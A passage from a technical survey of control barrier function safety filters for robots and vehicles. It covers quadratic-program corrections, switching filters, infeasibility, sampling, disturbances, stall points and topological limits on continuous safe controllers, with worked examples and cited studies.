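With r = r(1) = λ = 0.05, the bound is 0.02 after 1,000 steps, so at most 7% of the steps can be errors. After 100 steps the bound is 0.2, so up to 25% can be errors.

Huriot and colleagues apply this to a learned safety value function. At each step, their method compares the function's prediction for the chosen action with the value computed from the next observation. It hands control to a learned backup controller when the prediction minus the allowance is too low. In the long run, nominal actions then lead to a learned value below the required threshold on at most a fraction r of steps.

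This bound concerns the learned value, not actual failures, and neither the value function nor the backup controller has its own proof. The bound limits only the average error rate, so errors may come in clusters. At 100 control steps per second, a long-run rate of 1% allows an average of one error per second.

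## Correcting a controller at run time

A safety filter uses a certificate during operation. At every control step, the nominal controller computes an input u_nom for its task, and the filter either passes it on or changes it before it reaches the motors. The nominal controller can be a neural network with no safety guarantee of its own, even one that is still learning. Safety then depends on the filter and the function h it uses, where h is again positive for allowed states.

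### The closest permitted input

The most common filter chooses the input closest to u_nom that satisfies the CBF inequality:

minimise |u − u_nom|² over u in U

subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

For a control-affine system, the constraint is linear in the input u. If the input limits are also linear, finding the correction is a quadratic program. Tonkens and colleagues say a computer can solve this program more than 100 times a second for typical robots.

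With one constraint and no input limits, there is a formula for the solution. Let a = L_g h(x), and let

b = L_f h(x) + a · u_nom + α(h(x)).

The number b is the amount by which the nominal input satisfies the inequality. If b ≥ 0, the filter changes nothing. If b < 0, it has to add a correction w with a · w ≥ |b|. Since a · w is at most |a||w|, the correction must have length at least |b|/|a|, and only a vector that points along a achieves this length. So the solution is

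u = u_nom if b ≥ 0

u = u_nom + (|b|/|a|²)a if b < 0.

The correction acts only in the direction that changes h. Suppose the point robot is at (3, 4), one unit to the right of the disc, with u_nom = (−3, −4). With the signed distance and α(s) = s, the robot may approach the disc at a speed of at most 1. The filter returns (−1, −4), which slows the approach and leaves the downward motion unchanged. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general formula in which the distance between inputs can be weighted. A car's designer could use the weights to make the filter rely more on braking than on steering.

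Clipping the result to the input limits can violate the constraint. Suppose two inputs must each lie between −1 and 1, the constraint is u₁ + u₂ ≥ 1.5, and the nominal input is (1, −1). The formula gives (1.75, −0.25), which clipping turns into (1, −0.25), and this violates the constraint. The permitted input (1, 0.5) satisfies it, so the limits have to be part of the program.

### One disc, three corrections

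Now let the robot be at (0, 7) with the nominal controller u = −x, which drives it straight through the disc towards the origin. The nominal input is (0, −7).

As calculated earlier, with α(s) = s the robot may approach the disc from this position at a speed of up to 5/6 with the squared form and 1 with the signed distance. The filter therefore returns about (0, −0.83) and (0, −1), respectively. With the squared form and α(s) = 10s, the limit is ten times as high, about 8.3, so the filter makes no correction.

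| Function | α(s) | Filtered input at (0, 7) | Distance to disc after 1 unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared form | s | (0, −0.83) | 0.42 |
| Signed distance | s | (0, −1) | 0.37 |
| Squared form | 10s | (0, −7) | under 0.0001 |

All three filters enforce the same set and keep the robot out of the disc. They differ only in how the robot behaves before it reaches the disc. On this line, the first two filters slow the robot at any distance, while the third starts to slow it only when it is 0.79 units from the disc. Changing h from a distance to a squared distance will therefore probably require choosing α again. In all three cases the robot comes to a standstill near (0, 6), and Mestres and colleagues show that no choice of h or α would remove this stall point.

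The filter also optimizes only for the present moment. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) illustrates this with a system dx/dt = u that must keep x ≤ 0. With h = −x and α(s) = s, the quadratic program returns the smaller of u_nom and −x, so at x = −1 with u_nom = 3 it returns 1. The paper shows that this input is the best one at each instant but not over all future time. For a cost that the paper constructs, the best filter makes a correction twice as large. In this example it lowers the input by 4 instead of 2, giving −1, which moves the system away from the boundary.

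### Switching at the last moment

A least-restrictive filter uses the nominal input as long as the safety value function V is positive. When V reaches zero, it switches to a backup controller that keeps V as high as possible. The filter does not limit how fast h falls.

Suppose the cart coasts towards the wall at speed 4 with u_max = 1. The least-restrictive filter does nothing until p = 8, then brakes fully for 4 units of time, so the acceleration jumps from 0 to 1. A CBF filter with the stopping-distance function and α(s) = s starts braking at p = 12 and gradually increases the braking to about 94% of the limit. If two carts, one with each filter, pass p = 12 together, the cart with the CBF filter is 0.05 from the wall and moving at speed 0.2 when the other stops. Smooth braking adds almost no time here, but with α(s) = 0.25s the filter would start braking at p = 24.

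Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, compared such filters on a simulated blimp with four state variables. Its nominal controller flew towards a goal and ignored the spherical obstacles in the way. The least-restrictive filter needed the least computing time of the filters tested, but it produced high control energy and strong jerks. A smoother variant also waited until V reached zero, but then chose the input closest to the nominal one that kept V constant. This reduced energy and jerk. (The cart would gain nothing from this variant, because only full braking keeps V constant on the curved part of its boundary.)

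The third filter used V in the CBF inequality with α(s) = γs. It kept the blimp a positive distance from the obstacles throughout, but it had to solve an optimisation problem at every step. With γ = 0.75, the blimp took a long, winding path to the goal, while with γ = 4 it passed close to the obstacles. Borquez and colleagues recommend a high γ.

Abrupt corrections are a particular problem when the nominal controller is a person. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of filters with 83 drivers in a car-racing simulator. Its CBF filter used a learned function of state and input, like the Q described earlier. Drivers reported more control, comfort and satisfaction with this filter than with a conventional one that overrode them at the last moment, and safety was at least as good. The paper also notes that a CBF usually describes a smaller set than the largest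 safe set, so the smooth filter may close off states that the driver could have used. Using V as the CBF avoids this loss if V is exact.

Switching can also prevent the system from doing its task. In a simulated driving task by Huriot and colleagues, a car steering from camera images reached an average of 5.92 goals in 1,000 steps without a filter. With a filter that switched to a learned backup at a fixed threshold, it reached 1.16, and the backup was in control for 435 steps. The number of steps with a negative learned safety value, which is not a count of collisions, fell from 287 to 140. Their adaptive threshold reduced that count to between 20 and 54, depending on the target error rate, and the car reached 0.80 to 1.32 goals.

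Some filters use a known backup manoeuvre instead of a precomputed value function, and check by simulation whether the manoeuvre would still succeed. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three such methods (backup CBFs, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper). It identifies as a shared limitation that they often judge safety by whether the backup manoeuvre is feasible, not by whether the nominal controller could safely continue. In a simulation by Tonkens and colleagues, a quadcopter whose backup was to stop and hover stayed safe but got stuck in front of an obstacle and never reached the goal behind it.

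### No input satisfies the constraint

As Kim points out, the quadratic program may have no solution in some states if h is only a candidate. Kim also recorded these failures in the tests of robots with inertia described earlier. With both rates at 5 and a speed limit of 1 m/s, 50% of trials ended in a collision, but the solver reported a failure in only 1%. Over all settings, the solver failed in at most 8% of trials, while up to 82% ended in a collision, so a log without solver failures is poor evidence that a filter works.

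The best remedy is a function that accounts for the input limits, such as the stopping-distance function or one from Agrawal and Panagou's construction. For the cart at p = 1.5 and v = −1.5, the high-order CBF with a₁ = 1 required an input of at least 1.5, which exceeds u_max = 1. The stopping-distance function with α(s) = s requires only 0.75.

A common alternative is a slack variable δ, which relaxes the constraint at a price:

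minimise |u − u_nom|² + kδ²

subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)) − δ.

This program always has a solution because δ can be as large as necessary. But it no longer guarantees safety, since the CBF inequality may fail when δ is positive (Zinage and Bakolas, 2025, *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems*).

With a squared penalty on the slack, the relaxed program can violate the safety constraint even when a safe input is available. For the point robot above the disc, with u_nom = −x, the signed distance and α(s) = s, the nominal input needs a correction of 6 at every height. The relaxed program splits this into a correction of 6k/(1 + k) and a slack of 6/(1 + k). With k = 100, the slack is about 0.06, and the robot comes to rest 0.06 units inside the disc.

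A penalty proportional to δ, with δ ≥ 0, avoids this if its weight is large enough. In this example, any weight of at least 12 makes the program set δ to zero, provided that the required input is permitted. The slack δ is then positive only in states where the original program has no solution. It lets the program return an input in those states but does not make them safe. A designer can instead specify a backup controller for those states and prove separately what it achieves.

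### Several constraints conflict

Several constraints may each be satisfiable on their own even though no single input satisfies them all. If one obstacle requires u ≥ 0.5 and another requires u ≤ −0.5, the filter fails even if each obstacle's function is a valid CBF. This can't happen for the point robot with stationary obstacles, because u = 0 satisfies every constraint. The problem arises when the robot cannot stop instantly or the obstacles move, as with the two pedestrians in the earlier discussion of composite certificates.

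Tonkens and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated ground robot that had to keep moving at 0.1 m/s or faster. They computed a valid function for each of two obstacles and took the minimum. The result classified a region between the obstacles as safe, although the robot could not avoid a collision from there. When the robot discovered the obstacles while driving, a filter using this minimum led to collisions. Recomputing the value function from scratch for both obstacles was too slow and also led to collisions.

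Another method was more successful. It starts from the existing function and updates only grid cells near the boundary where the value is still falling. Running on an ordinary processor without a graphics card, it avoided collisions in 9 of 10 runs. In the remaining run, a communication delay may have kept the new function from reaching the filter in time.

*A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints* (2024) also uses a soft minimum, which merges several CBFs and the input limits into one smooth constraint with a closed-form solution. This avoids the need for a general solver, whose computing time typically grows with the cube of the number of inputs. But if no input satisfies all the original constraints, merging them does not create one, so someone must still show that the merged function satisfies its own condition.

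Zinage and Bakolas also merge safety, stability and input limits into one function, and prove that the quadratic program has a solution if such a function exists. Their method can require the state to be in at least one of several sets, or in all of them. A program with a separate constraint for each set would always require all of them, which is too strict when one is enough. However, they assume that a safe and stabilising controller exists, which Kim wants authors to verify.

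### The input jumps

The invariance theorem for CBFs assumes a Lipschitz controller. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) states that, for one constraint and unlimited inputs, the quadratic program provides such a controller if h is a CBF and the nominal controller, α and the gradient of h are locally Lipschitz. The CBF inequality must also have a strict solution, so that the formula for the program's solution never divides by zero. The filtered input still has a kink where the correction begins. *Characterizing Smooth Safety Filters via the Implicit Function Theorem* (2023) describes a family of filters without this kink.

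With several constraints, the input can fail to be Lipschitz even if every coefficient varies smoothly. Zinage and Bakolas cite an example by Robinson with four inputs, four constraints and two state variables. Near the origin, for 0 < x₁ < 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁²/2, the fourth input of the solution is x₂/x₁. Moving from (s, 0) to (s, s²/2) changes the state by s²/2 and this input by s/2. The ratio of input change to state change is therefore 1/s, which grows without limit as s approaches zero. The input is continuous but not Lipschitz, so the theorem does not apply.

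Real controllers have other sources of jumps. Kim mentions changes in which constraints are active, degenerate programs and the solver's numerical tolerances. A function with kinks, such as the distance to the nearest of two obstacles, can suddenly change the correction's direction. A switching filter may alternate rapidly between its two controllers when the nominal one keeps pushing the system back to the boundary.

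Hysteresis reduces this chatter by using one threshold for switching to the backup and another for switching back. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025) uses a smoothed form of hysteresis in a controller for systems with unknown parameters. Even with three hand-tuned parameters, the input still chattered as the system approached the boundary. A second version avoided the chatter but applies to a narrower range of problems. It filters an idealised reference model and adds a buffer for the difference between that model and the real system.

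### The filter runs only at sampling times

A digital filter checks the inequality only when it computes an input, then holds that input until the next step, so the inequality can fail in between. For example, at (0, 7), the squared form with α(s) = 10s leaves the input at (0, −7). Holding that input for 0.2 units of time takes the robot to (0, 5.6), which is inside the disc.

For a head-on approach with the signed distance and α(s) = as, the robot covers at most a fraction aΔt of its remaining distance in a step of length Δt, so it stays outside the disc if aΔt ≤ 1. A filter that runs 100 times per unit of time can use any a up to 100. This bound qualifies the suggestion by Borquez and colleagues that a very high γ can remove the need for tuning. As γ grows, their CBF filter approaches the variant that waits until V reaches zero, so it eventually loses its protection against late corrections.

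A least-restrictive filter is especially sensitive to delay. Suppose the cart is coasting at speed 4 and passes p = 8 just after a check. With Δt = 0.01, it may travel another 0.04 units before braking and then hit the wall at a speed of about 0.28. In the blimp simulation, both filters that waited for V to reach zero let the blimp enter the obstacles slightly because of the finite time step and grid. Borquez and colleagues therefore switched at a positive value of V on a real wheeled robot.

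The required threshold depends on how far V can fall in one time step under the worst nominal input. If the nominal controller accelerates towards the wall at full power, the cart's V falls at a rate of 8 when v = −4, so a time step of 0.01 requires a threshold of about 0.08.

### The model is wrong

Wind, friction and modelling errors change the rate at which h falls. If the system obeys dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + w(x)d and the disturbance d lies in a known set, a robust filter includes the worst case in the constraint:

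L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + min over d of L_w h(x)d ≥ −α(h(x)).

Suppose a current can push the point robot in any direction at a speed of up to 0.5. With the signed distance and α(s) = s, the robot one unit above the disc may approach at a speed of at most 0.5 instead of 1. If there is no current, it stops half a unit from the disc. Without the robust term, a steady current towards the disc would carry it half a unit inside. With α(s) = 10s, both distances shrink to 0.05, but the filter reacts later and needs more frequent sampling.

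A robust term guarantees safety only if the bound on d is correct and the constraint still has a solution. On the boundary of the cart's largest safe set, even full braking only keeps h constant, so any push towards the wall leaves the constraint with no solution. The designer then has to recompute h with the disturbance included.

### Adapting the function during operation

Tonkens and colleagues tested whether a robot can do this recomputation while it is moving. A quadcopter flew towards a goal with a second obstacle hidden behind the first. When the obstacle came into view, the computer updated the value function, which converged again in under 2 seconds. The quadcopter reached the goal in all 10 trials, but collided in all 10 trials where the same filter ran without the new information. In another test, a fan blew across a narrow passage. The quadcopter got through in 9 of 10 trials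 with the adaptive filter and hit the wall in all 10 with the version that assumed still air.

One failure in ten trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% at 95% confidence. The comparison shows that the filter needs information about a change, but not whether this method is better than another adaptive one. The filter ran 50 times a second while the value function updated only 2 to 5 times a second, so during the 2 seconds of convergence the filter could run up to 100 times with a function that was not yet valid. The experiments also used motion capture, simulated sensors and wind bounds fitted in advance. The method requires a known model, and the researchers applied it at run time to systems with at most four state variables.

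### Measuring safety by the effort needed to cause failure

A filter that bounds only the disturbance at each moment must allow for a disturbance that stays at full strength forever. This makes the filter very conservative when the real disturbances are short and strong, such as gusts. *LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) limits the total effort of the disturbance instead. Its function J(x) is the least total effort that could cause a failure from state x if the robot follows a fixed backup controller.

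For the cart with u_max = 1 and a backup that brakes fully, let the effort be the size of the disturbing acceleration added up over time. The cheapest way to cause a collision is one sudden shove at the start. It must raise the approach speed to √(2p), from which the cart can no longer stop, so

J = √(2p) − |v| when v ≤ 0.

At p = 12.5 and v = −4, J is 5 − 4 = 1. At p = 4.5 and v = 0, J is 3. The ordinary value function V is 4.5 in both states, because the cart could stop 4.5 units from the wall in either case. V does not reflect that the shove needed to cause a collision is only a third as large in the first state as in the second.

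So and colleagues prove that, under suitable smoothness assumptions, J − D is a CBF for the undisturbed system for any D > 0. A filter that switches to the backup whenever J falls to D also keeps the disturbed system safe as long as the total effort stays below D. Their proof uses only the effort since J last crossed D, so this limit effectively resets whenever the robot recovers.

This simple filter chatters near J = D. Adding the quadratic program smooths the corrections, and the backup still takes over when J ≤ D or the program has no solution. A third version avoids switching, but it must track how much effort the disturbance has already used, which a robot may not be able to measure.

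To approximate J for larger systems, So and colleagues train an adversary to cause failures with as little effort as possible, then train the backup so that causing those failures takes more effort. One round was enough in all their experiments. They compared the result to hand-designed CBFs and learned Hamilton-Jacobi value functions, both with and without a worst-case disturbance. For each method, they tried 40 combinations of α and D, with 200 simulated runs per combination.

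In one task, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s had to cross 12 metres through a crowd of five agents that moved at 0.9 m/s and sometimes swerved towards it. LEAP-CBF gave the best trade-off between avoiding collisions and reaching the finish line. The worst-case value function allowed too many collisions when its disturbance bound was small and limited the robot's progress when the bound was large. In another task, six robots had to swap places with a motor delay that had not occurred in training. LEAP-CBF performed best as the delay grew.

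They also tested a four-legged robot that had 30 seconds to visit four waypoints while a small drone repeatedly turned towards it. LEAP-CBF again had the best results for collisions and progress, followed by the worst-case value function. But the budget guarantee applies to the exact J, and they have no proof that training converges to it. If the learned J is too high, the filter would hand over to the backup too late.

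## How the shape of a set limits any controller

A filter with a valid CBF keeps a system in its safe set, but doesn't guarantee that the system completes its task. With all three filters compared earlier, the point robot stopped above the disc near (0, 6), although its nominal controller alone would have taken it to the origin. A designer can fix some of these failures by tuning α, the filter's weights, or the nominal controller. Others follow from the shape of the safe set, so choosing a different function to describe the set doesn't remove them.

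The results below assume that the goal lies inside the safe set and that the nominal controller, without a filter, would bring the system to the goal from every starting state. Inputs are unlimited unless stated otherwise.

### Where a filtered system stands still

The filter cannot create a new resting point in the interior of the safe set. While it is correcting, it holds dh/dt at exactly −α(h), which is zero only on the boundary. While it is not correcting, the system follows the nominal controller and rests only at the goal. On the boundary, the system stalls wherever the correction exactly cancels the nominal motion. Mestres and colleagues write this condition as

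f(x) + g(x)u_nom = −s g(x)G(x)⁻¹g(x)ᵀ∇h(x) for some s > 0,

where the matrix G contains the weights that the filter puts on the inputs. For a robot whose input is its velocity, and with equal weights, the right side is −s∇h(x). The robot therefore stalls where the nominal controller drives it into the boundary at a right angle.

The rate α does not appear in the condition because α(0) = 0. The choice of h doesn't affect the condition either. If two functions describe the same set and have nonzero gradients on its boundary, their gradients have the same direction at each boundary point and differ only in length, which the number s absorbs.

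For the disc with centre q = (0, 4) and radius 2, the gradient at a point x on the circle points along x − q. With u_nom = −x, the condition requires x to be a positive multiple of x − q, so x must lie on the line through the origin and q. This line meets the circle at (0, 6) and (0, 2). At (0, 6), x − q is (0, 2) and the multiple is 3, so the robot stalls. At (0, 2), x − q is (0, −2) and the multiple is −1, so the robot does not stall, because the nominal motion leads away from the disc.

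To see what happens near it, let θ be the robot's angle from the top of the circle, measured at the disc's centre. The filter cancels the part of the nominal velocity that points into the disc and leaves the part along the circle, which is 4 sin θ. Dividing by the radius gives

dθ/dt = 2 sin θ.

Any deviation from the top of the circle grows, while the robot's distance from the circle shrinks at the rate set by α. The top is therefore a saddle, a resting point that attracts in one direction and repels in another. Only robots that start exactly on the vertical line above the disc end at (0, 6). A robot that meets the upper side of the circle anywhere else slides around it to θ = 120°, where the nominal velocity no longer points into the disc, and then continues to the origin.

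The saddle can still delay the robot. A robot that meets the circle 1° from the top takes about 2.6 units of time to slide to 120°, and each tenfold reduction in that initial angle adds 1.15 units. The slide takes more than 5 units only if the robot meets the circle within about 0.009° of the top.

### Curvature decides whether a stall point is a trap

The square that just contains the disc has the same stall point, (0, 6), but on its flat upper side the horizontal part of the nominal velocity is −x₁, which pushes the robot back to the middle. The stall point now attracts from every direction, so it is a trap. If α is so steep that the filter acts only at the edge, the trap catches every robot that starts above the square and within about 18° of the vertical as seen from the goal, a range that covers a tenth of all directions.

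A short derivation gives the general rule. Suppose the nominal velocity has size w and points straight at the goal, which lies at distance D from the stall point. Near the stall point, a convex obstacle's boundary is close to a circle of some radius R. Move the robot a small distance s along the boundary. The outward normal turns by the angle s/R and the direction to the goal turns by s/D, so the nominal velocity acquires a component along the boundary of

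ws(1/R − 1/D),

counted as positive when it leads away from the stall point. If R is smaller than D, the robot moves away and the point is a saddle. If R is larger than D, the robot returns and the point is a trap. For the disc, w = 6, R = 2 and D = 6, which gives 2s, in agreement with the equation for θ.

A disc can never trap a robot that heads straight for its goal, because the goal lies beyond the disc and D is therefore at least 2R. A flat side has infinite R, so it always traps the robot when the goal is directly behind it. In a dent, the boundary curves towards the robot, so 1/R is negative and the dent traps the robot whatever the value of D.

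The ellipse drawn earlier around a car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide has a radius of curvature R ≈ 5.66 metres at the middle of its long side, and is 2.83 metres wide there. It traps a point robot that approaches this side head-on if the goal is directly across the car from it, less than 2.83 metres from the ellipse's far side. The enclosing circle forbids more space but creates no trap, so a tighter description of an obstacle is not always better for reaching a goal.

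Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, proved a related condition for a program with an extra constraint that requires progress towards the goal. A control Lyapunov function measures this progress. It is lowest at the goal, and some input can always decrease it. The condition compares the curvature of this function with that of h at the stall point.

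An example by Reis and colleagues shows that a disc can trap a robot that does not head straight for the goal. The disc has centre (0, 3) and radius 1.5. The Lyapunov function pulls the robot six times as strongly sideways as vertically. With the plain filter and the nominal velocity (−6x₁, −x₂), the robot stalls at (0, 4.5). Moving it a distance s sideways adds a pull of 6s back towards the middle, while the curvature adds only 4.5s/1.5 = 3s outwards. In their simulation, a robot that started at (4, 4), well clear of the disc, still ended up trapped.

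A designer can sometimes remove a trap by making the filter penalize corrections along the boundary less than corrections perpendicular to it. Suppose the filter weights the squared correction by g₁ along the boundary and by g₂ perpendicular to it. The condition of Mestres and colleagues then implies that the curvature term 1/R is multiplied by g₂/g₁. For the ellipse with the goal at D = 4, the trap becomes a saddle once g₂/g₁ exceeds 5.66/4 ≈ 1.41. Raising g₂/g₁ doesn't help at a flat side, where the curvature term is zero, and it makes a dent worse.

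Changing the nominal controller is another option. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) starts with a linear controller that gets stuck at a circular obstacle from some starting states. After the controller is trained with the filter in the loop, all the plotted trajectories reach the goal. One unstable stall point seems to remain, which is the best possible outcome for a linear controller and a single circular obstacle.

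### Counting stall points

In the plane, the shape of the safe set restricts how many stall points there can be. Mestres and colleagues prove that a bounded obstacle in one piece produces an odd number k of them, of which (k + 1)/2 are saddles and (k − 1)/2 are traps. (They assume that the CBF inequality has a strict solution throughout the set and that every stall point is either a saddle or a trap. Along a flat piece of boundary, stall points can also fill a whole segment.)

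The proof uses the paths that lead into the saddles. Together with the obstacle, these paths divide the plane into as many regions as there are saddles. Trajectories cannot cross the paths, and each region contains exactly one attracting point, either the goal or a trap. So there is one more saddle than there are traps.

The disc with the uneven pull has k = 3. Besides the trap at (0, 4.5), it has saddles at about (1.37, 3.6) and (−1.37, 3.6). The paths into the saddles separate the robots that end in the trap from those that reach the goal.

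If the safe set is bounded and in one piece, with no obstacle inside it, k is even, possibly zero, and half of the stall points are saddles. A robot that drives straight to a goal inside a convex region never stalls, because its velocity always points inwards at the boundary. But convexity alone does not prevent stalling. Mestres and colleagues take a disc of radius √10 around (0, 2) and the nominal velocity (−5x₁ + 8x₂, −2x₁ + 3x₂), whose trajectories reach the origin but can swing far out first. At the boundary point (3, 3), this velocity equals (9, 3) and points straight out of the disc. The filter cancels it and the robot is trapped there, although the nominal controller would have left the disc and come back. Using −x as the nominal velocity removes this trap.

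For some nonconvex obstacles, no linear nominal controller removes the trap. In another of their examples, a planar linear system dx/dt = Ax + Bu with a single input has to avoid a U-shaped obstacle that opens away from the goal. The controller can only add multiples of the vector B, so the system can stand still only where Ax is parallel to B. These states form a line through the goal, and no controller can move that line. The line meets the inside of the U at (3.157, 7.619), which is a trap for every linear controller that stabilises the goal. The argument does not show whether a nonlinear controller could avoid it.

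### Safe trajectories that never settle

A filtered system can also stay safe while its state grows without limit. Take a mass on a spring with position y and velocity v, which in suitable units obeys

dy/dt = v, dv/dt = −y − 2ζv + u,

where ζ is the damping. The nominal input is zero, and with positive damping the mass settles at y = 0. Let the specification be h = v − 0.5y + 1 ≥ 0. A state with y > 2 satisfies it only if v is at least 0.5y − 1, which is positive, so y has to grow, and faster the larger it gets. From these states, every safe controller sends the mass off to infinity. Mestres and colleagues prove that for any linear system with fewer inputs than states, some constraint of this linear form has the same effect.

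From y < 2, a controller with unlimited input could stop the mass and return slowly and safely, but the filter might not. Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly which states return under the filter in *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*. While the filter is correcting, the damping coefficient changes from 2ζ to α − 0.5. If α is below 0.5, the coefficient is negative and the filter adds energy to the oscillation. With ζ = 0 and α = 0.3, oscillations of amplitude up to 0.257 never activate the filter, but slightly larger ones spiral outwards.

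With ζ = 0.1 and α below 0.2955, a closed orbit surrounds the states that return to y = 0. Above that value, the border of their region consists of the paths into a saddle at y = 2, v = 0. Tuning α therefore changes which states return, but the safe states that return form a bounded region as long as the nominal system oscillates. The region can be unbounded only if the nominal system returns without oscillating and α is at least the decay rate of its slower component.

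The cause is the motion that remains when the controller holds h at zero. In this example it is dy/dt = 0.5y − 1, which moves away from y = 2. With the constraint v + 0.5y + 1 ≥ 0 it would be dy/dt = −0.5y − 1, which settles. Control engineers call a constraint minimum phase if this remaining motion settles. Kiss and colleagues prove that a planar linear system with one linear, minimum-phase constraint reaches its goal from every state, for every α(s) = as with a > 0. The same holds for the cart and the wall with a high-order CBF and unlimited brakes, because fixing both position and velocity at the boundary leaves no remaining motion. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) derives minimum-phase conditions by input-output linearisation, which means making h follow linear dynamics and then examining the remaining motion.

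Whether a car can recover while a safety filter enforces a constraint can depend on its speed. Kiss and colleagues model a test car whose filter may adjust the steering to keep the sideslip angle, the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel, below 2°. Below 12.9 m/s, the constraint is minimum phase, and the car returns to straight driving from every state. At 30 m/s, the constraint is not minimum phase, and a car with zero sideslip recovers only if its yaw rate is between −5 and 29 degrees per second. Outside that range, the filter keeps the sideslip within the limit by steering increasingly hard while the yaw rate grows. The model has linear tyres and no steering limit, so a real car would soon leave the range where the model is valid, and the sideslip guarantee would no longer apply.

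Mestres and colleagues show that when the obstacle is bounded, a steep enough linear α ensures that all trajectories that start in a chosen bounded region stay bounded. In the plane, a steep enough α also rules out limit cycles (closed orbits that the system can follow for ever), so every bounded trajectory ends at the goal or at a stall point.

In three dimensions, tuning α no longer guarantees this. Mestres and colleagues place a ball of radius 1 at (2, 0, 0). The nominal motion approaches the x₁-axis at rate 6 while rotating about it, but moves along that axis towards the goal only at rate 1. At x₁ = 2.4, on the far side of the ball from the goal, the filtered robot can circle on the surface forever. This orbit lies on the boundary, so it exists for every choice of h and α. The calculation used for the disc shows that the orbit repels nearby trajectories. On the surface, robots inside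 the circle slide to a trap at (3, 0, 0) and those outside it escape towards the goal, so the circle separates the two outcomes as the two saddles did for the disc with the uneven pull.

A limit cycle can also attract trajectories. In a three-variable linear example by Kiss and colleagues, the constraint is minimum phase and the system is stable both with the filter permanently on and with it permanently off. Yet every trajectory they computed from outside a narrow region around the goal ended in a limit cycle, because the filter kept switching on and off. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) shows that such cycles cannot occur if a single quadratic function decreases both with the filter on and with it off. Kiss and colleagues also found a system whose nominal controller is unstable and which moves chaotically without ever violating its constraint.

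### Why a bounded obstacle always leaves an exception

The saddle above the disc reflects a limit on any continuous controller, not a defect of the quadratic program. Suppose a continuous controller with unique trajectories keeps the robot out of the disc, stabilises the goal at the origin and brings the robot there from every allowed position. If robots start together from every point on a ring around the disc, the ring they form moves and deforms continuously. Eventually all of it lies in a small neighbourhood of the goal, where it could shrink to a point. But a ring around the disc cannot shrink to a point without crossing the disc, so at least one robot must fail to reach the goal.

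This argument uses neither h nor α. It also applies to robots with inertia, since the robots on the ring can all start at rest. In three dimensions, a sphere of starting points around the obstacle replaces the ring. The argument does not apply to the cart and the wall because no loop of states encloses the wall.

Mestres and Cortés conclude that if part of the unsafe set is bounded and separate from the rest, there is no control Lyapunov–barrier function, a single smooth function that certifies both safety and arrival at the goal. There is also no pair of a CBF and a control Lyapunov function for which, in every safe state except the goal, some input strictly satisfies both inequalities. In *Characterization of Safe Stabilization and Control Lyapunov–Barrier Functions via Zubov Equation Formulation*, Meng and Liu (2026) add that the geometry of the safe set can rule out continuous stabilising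 feedback even when the obstacle is unbounded.

### When a safe set has no continuous safe controller

A set's topology can also make it impossible for a continuous controller to keep a system safe, even when there is no goal to reach. de Sa and Ames base their conditions on the Euler characteristic. For a set in the plane that has been cut into simple pieces, this is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. A square has 4 − 4 + 1 = 1, and a disc also has 1. Each hole subtracts 1, so a ring-shaped region has 0 and a disc with two holes has −1.

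By the Poincaré–Hopf theorem, if a closed and bounded set with a smooth boundary has a nonzero Euler characteristic, any continuous motion that never points out of it must stand still somewhere in it. In the plane, the theorem also gives the number of attracting points minus the number of saddles, which equals the Euler characteristic. This extends the count of stall points to several obstacles. A large disc with m obstacles removed has Euler characteristic 1 − m. If the motion points inwards at the outer edge and all resting points are attracting points or saddles, then

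1 + traps − saddles = 1 − m, so saddles = traps + m.

Every separate obstacle therefore creates at least one saddle. With the second disc at (0, −4), the robot heading for the origin has saddles at (0, 6) and (0, −6).

De Sa and Ames test whether a continuous safe controller exists by comparing the closed loop with another velocity field Z that never points into the set on its boundary. A safe closed loop never points out of the set there, so the closed-loop velocity minus Z never points out either. If the set's Euler characteristic is nonzero, this difference is zero at some state x in the set, where a permitted input produces the velocity Z(x). For such a set, if no permitted input produces Z(x) at any state x in the set, no continuous safe controller exists.

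Their example is dx/dt = x + u in the plane, where u must have length exactly 1 and the safe set is the unit disc. With h = 1 − |x|², the input u = −x/|x| gives

dh/dt = 2|x|(1 − |x|) ≥ 0,

and at the centre dh/dt is zero for every input. So h is a CBF for every α. Now choose Z(x) = x, which points outwards on the circle. Matching it would require u = 0, which is not permitted, so no continuous controller can keep the system in the disc.

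On the circle, the drift points outwards with speed 1, and only u = −x cancels it, so u goes once round the circle as x does. A continuous controller would have to extend these inputs over the whole disc while keeping their length at 1, which is impossible. If shorter inputs were allowed, u = −x would work everywhere and hold the system still.

When the CBF inequality holds strictly, or also holds in a neighbourhood outside the set, de Sa and Ames derive a stronger condition. The system must be able to match every sufficiently small velocity field somewhere in or near the set. This is close to Roger Brockett's 1983 condition for stabilising a single point. A satellite that can control its rotation about only two of three axes does not meet the condition, because it cannot turn about the third axis even slowly.

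The satellite can still be kept safe, because the inputs in this model are rotation rates and zero input keeps it in any set it starts in. But if the set is closed and bounded with a nonzero Euler characteristic, no continuous controller can also satisfy the CBF inequality outside the set. Satisfying it there would bring the satellite back after a disturbance. For sets with Euler characteristic zero, such as a ring-shaped region, these conditions do not rule out such a controller.

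### Ways around the obstruction

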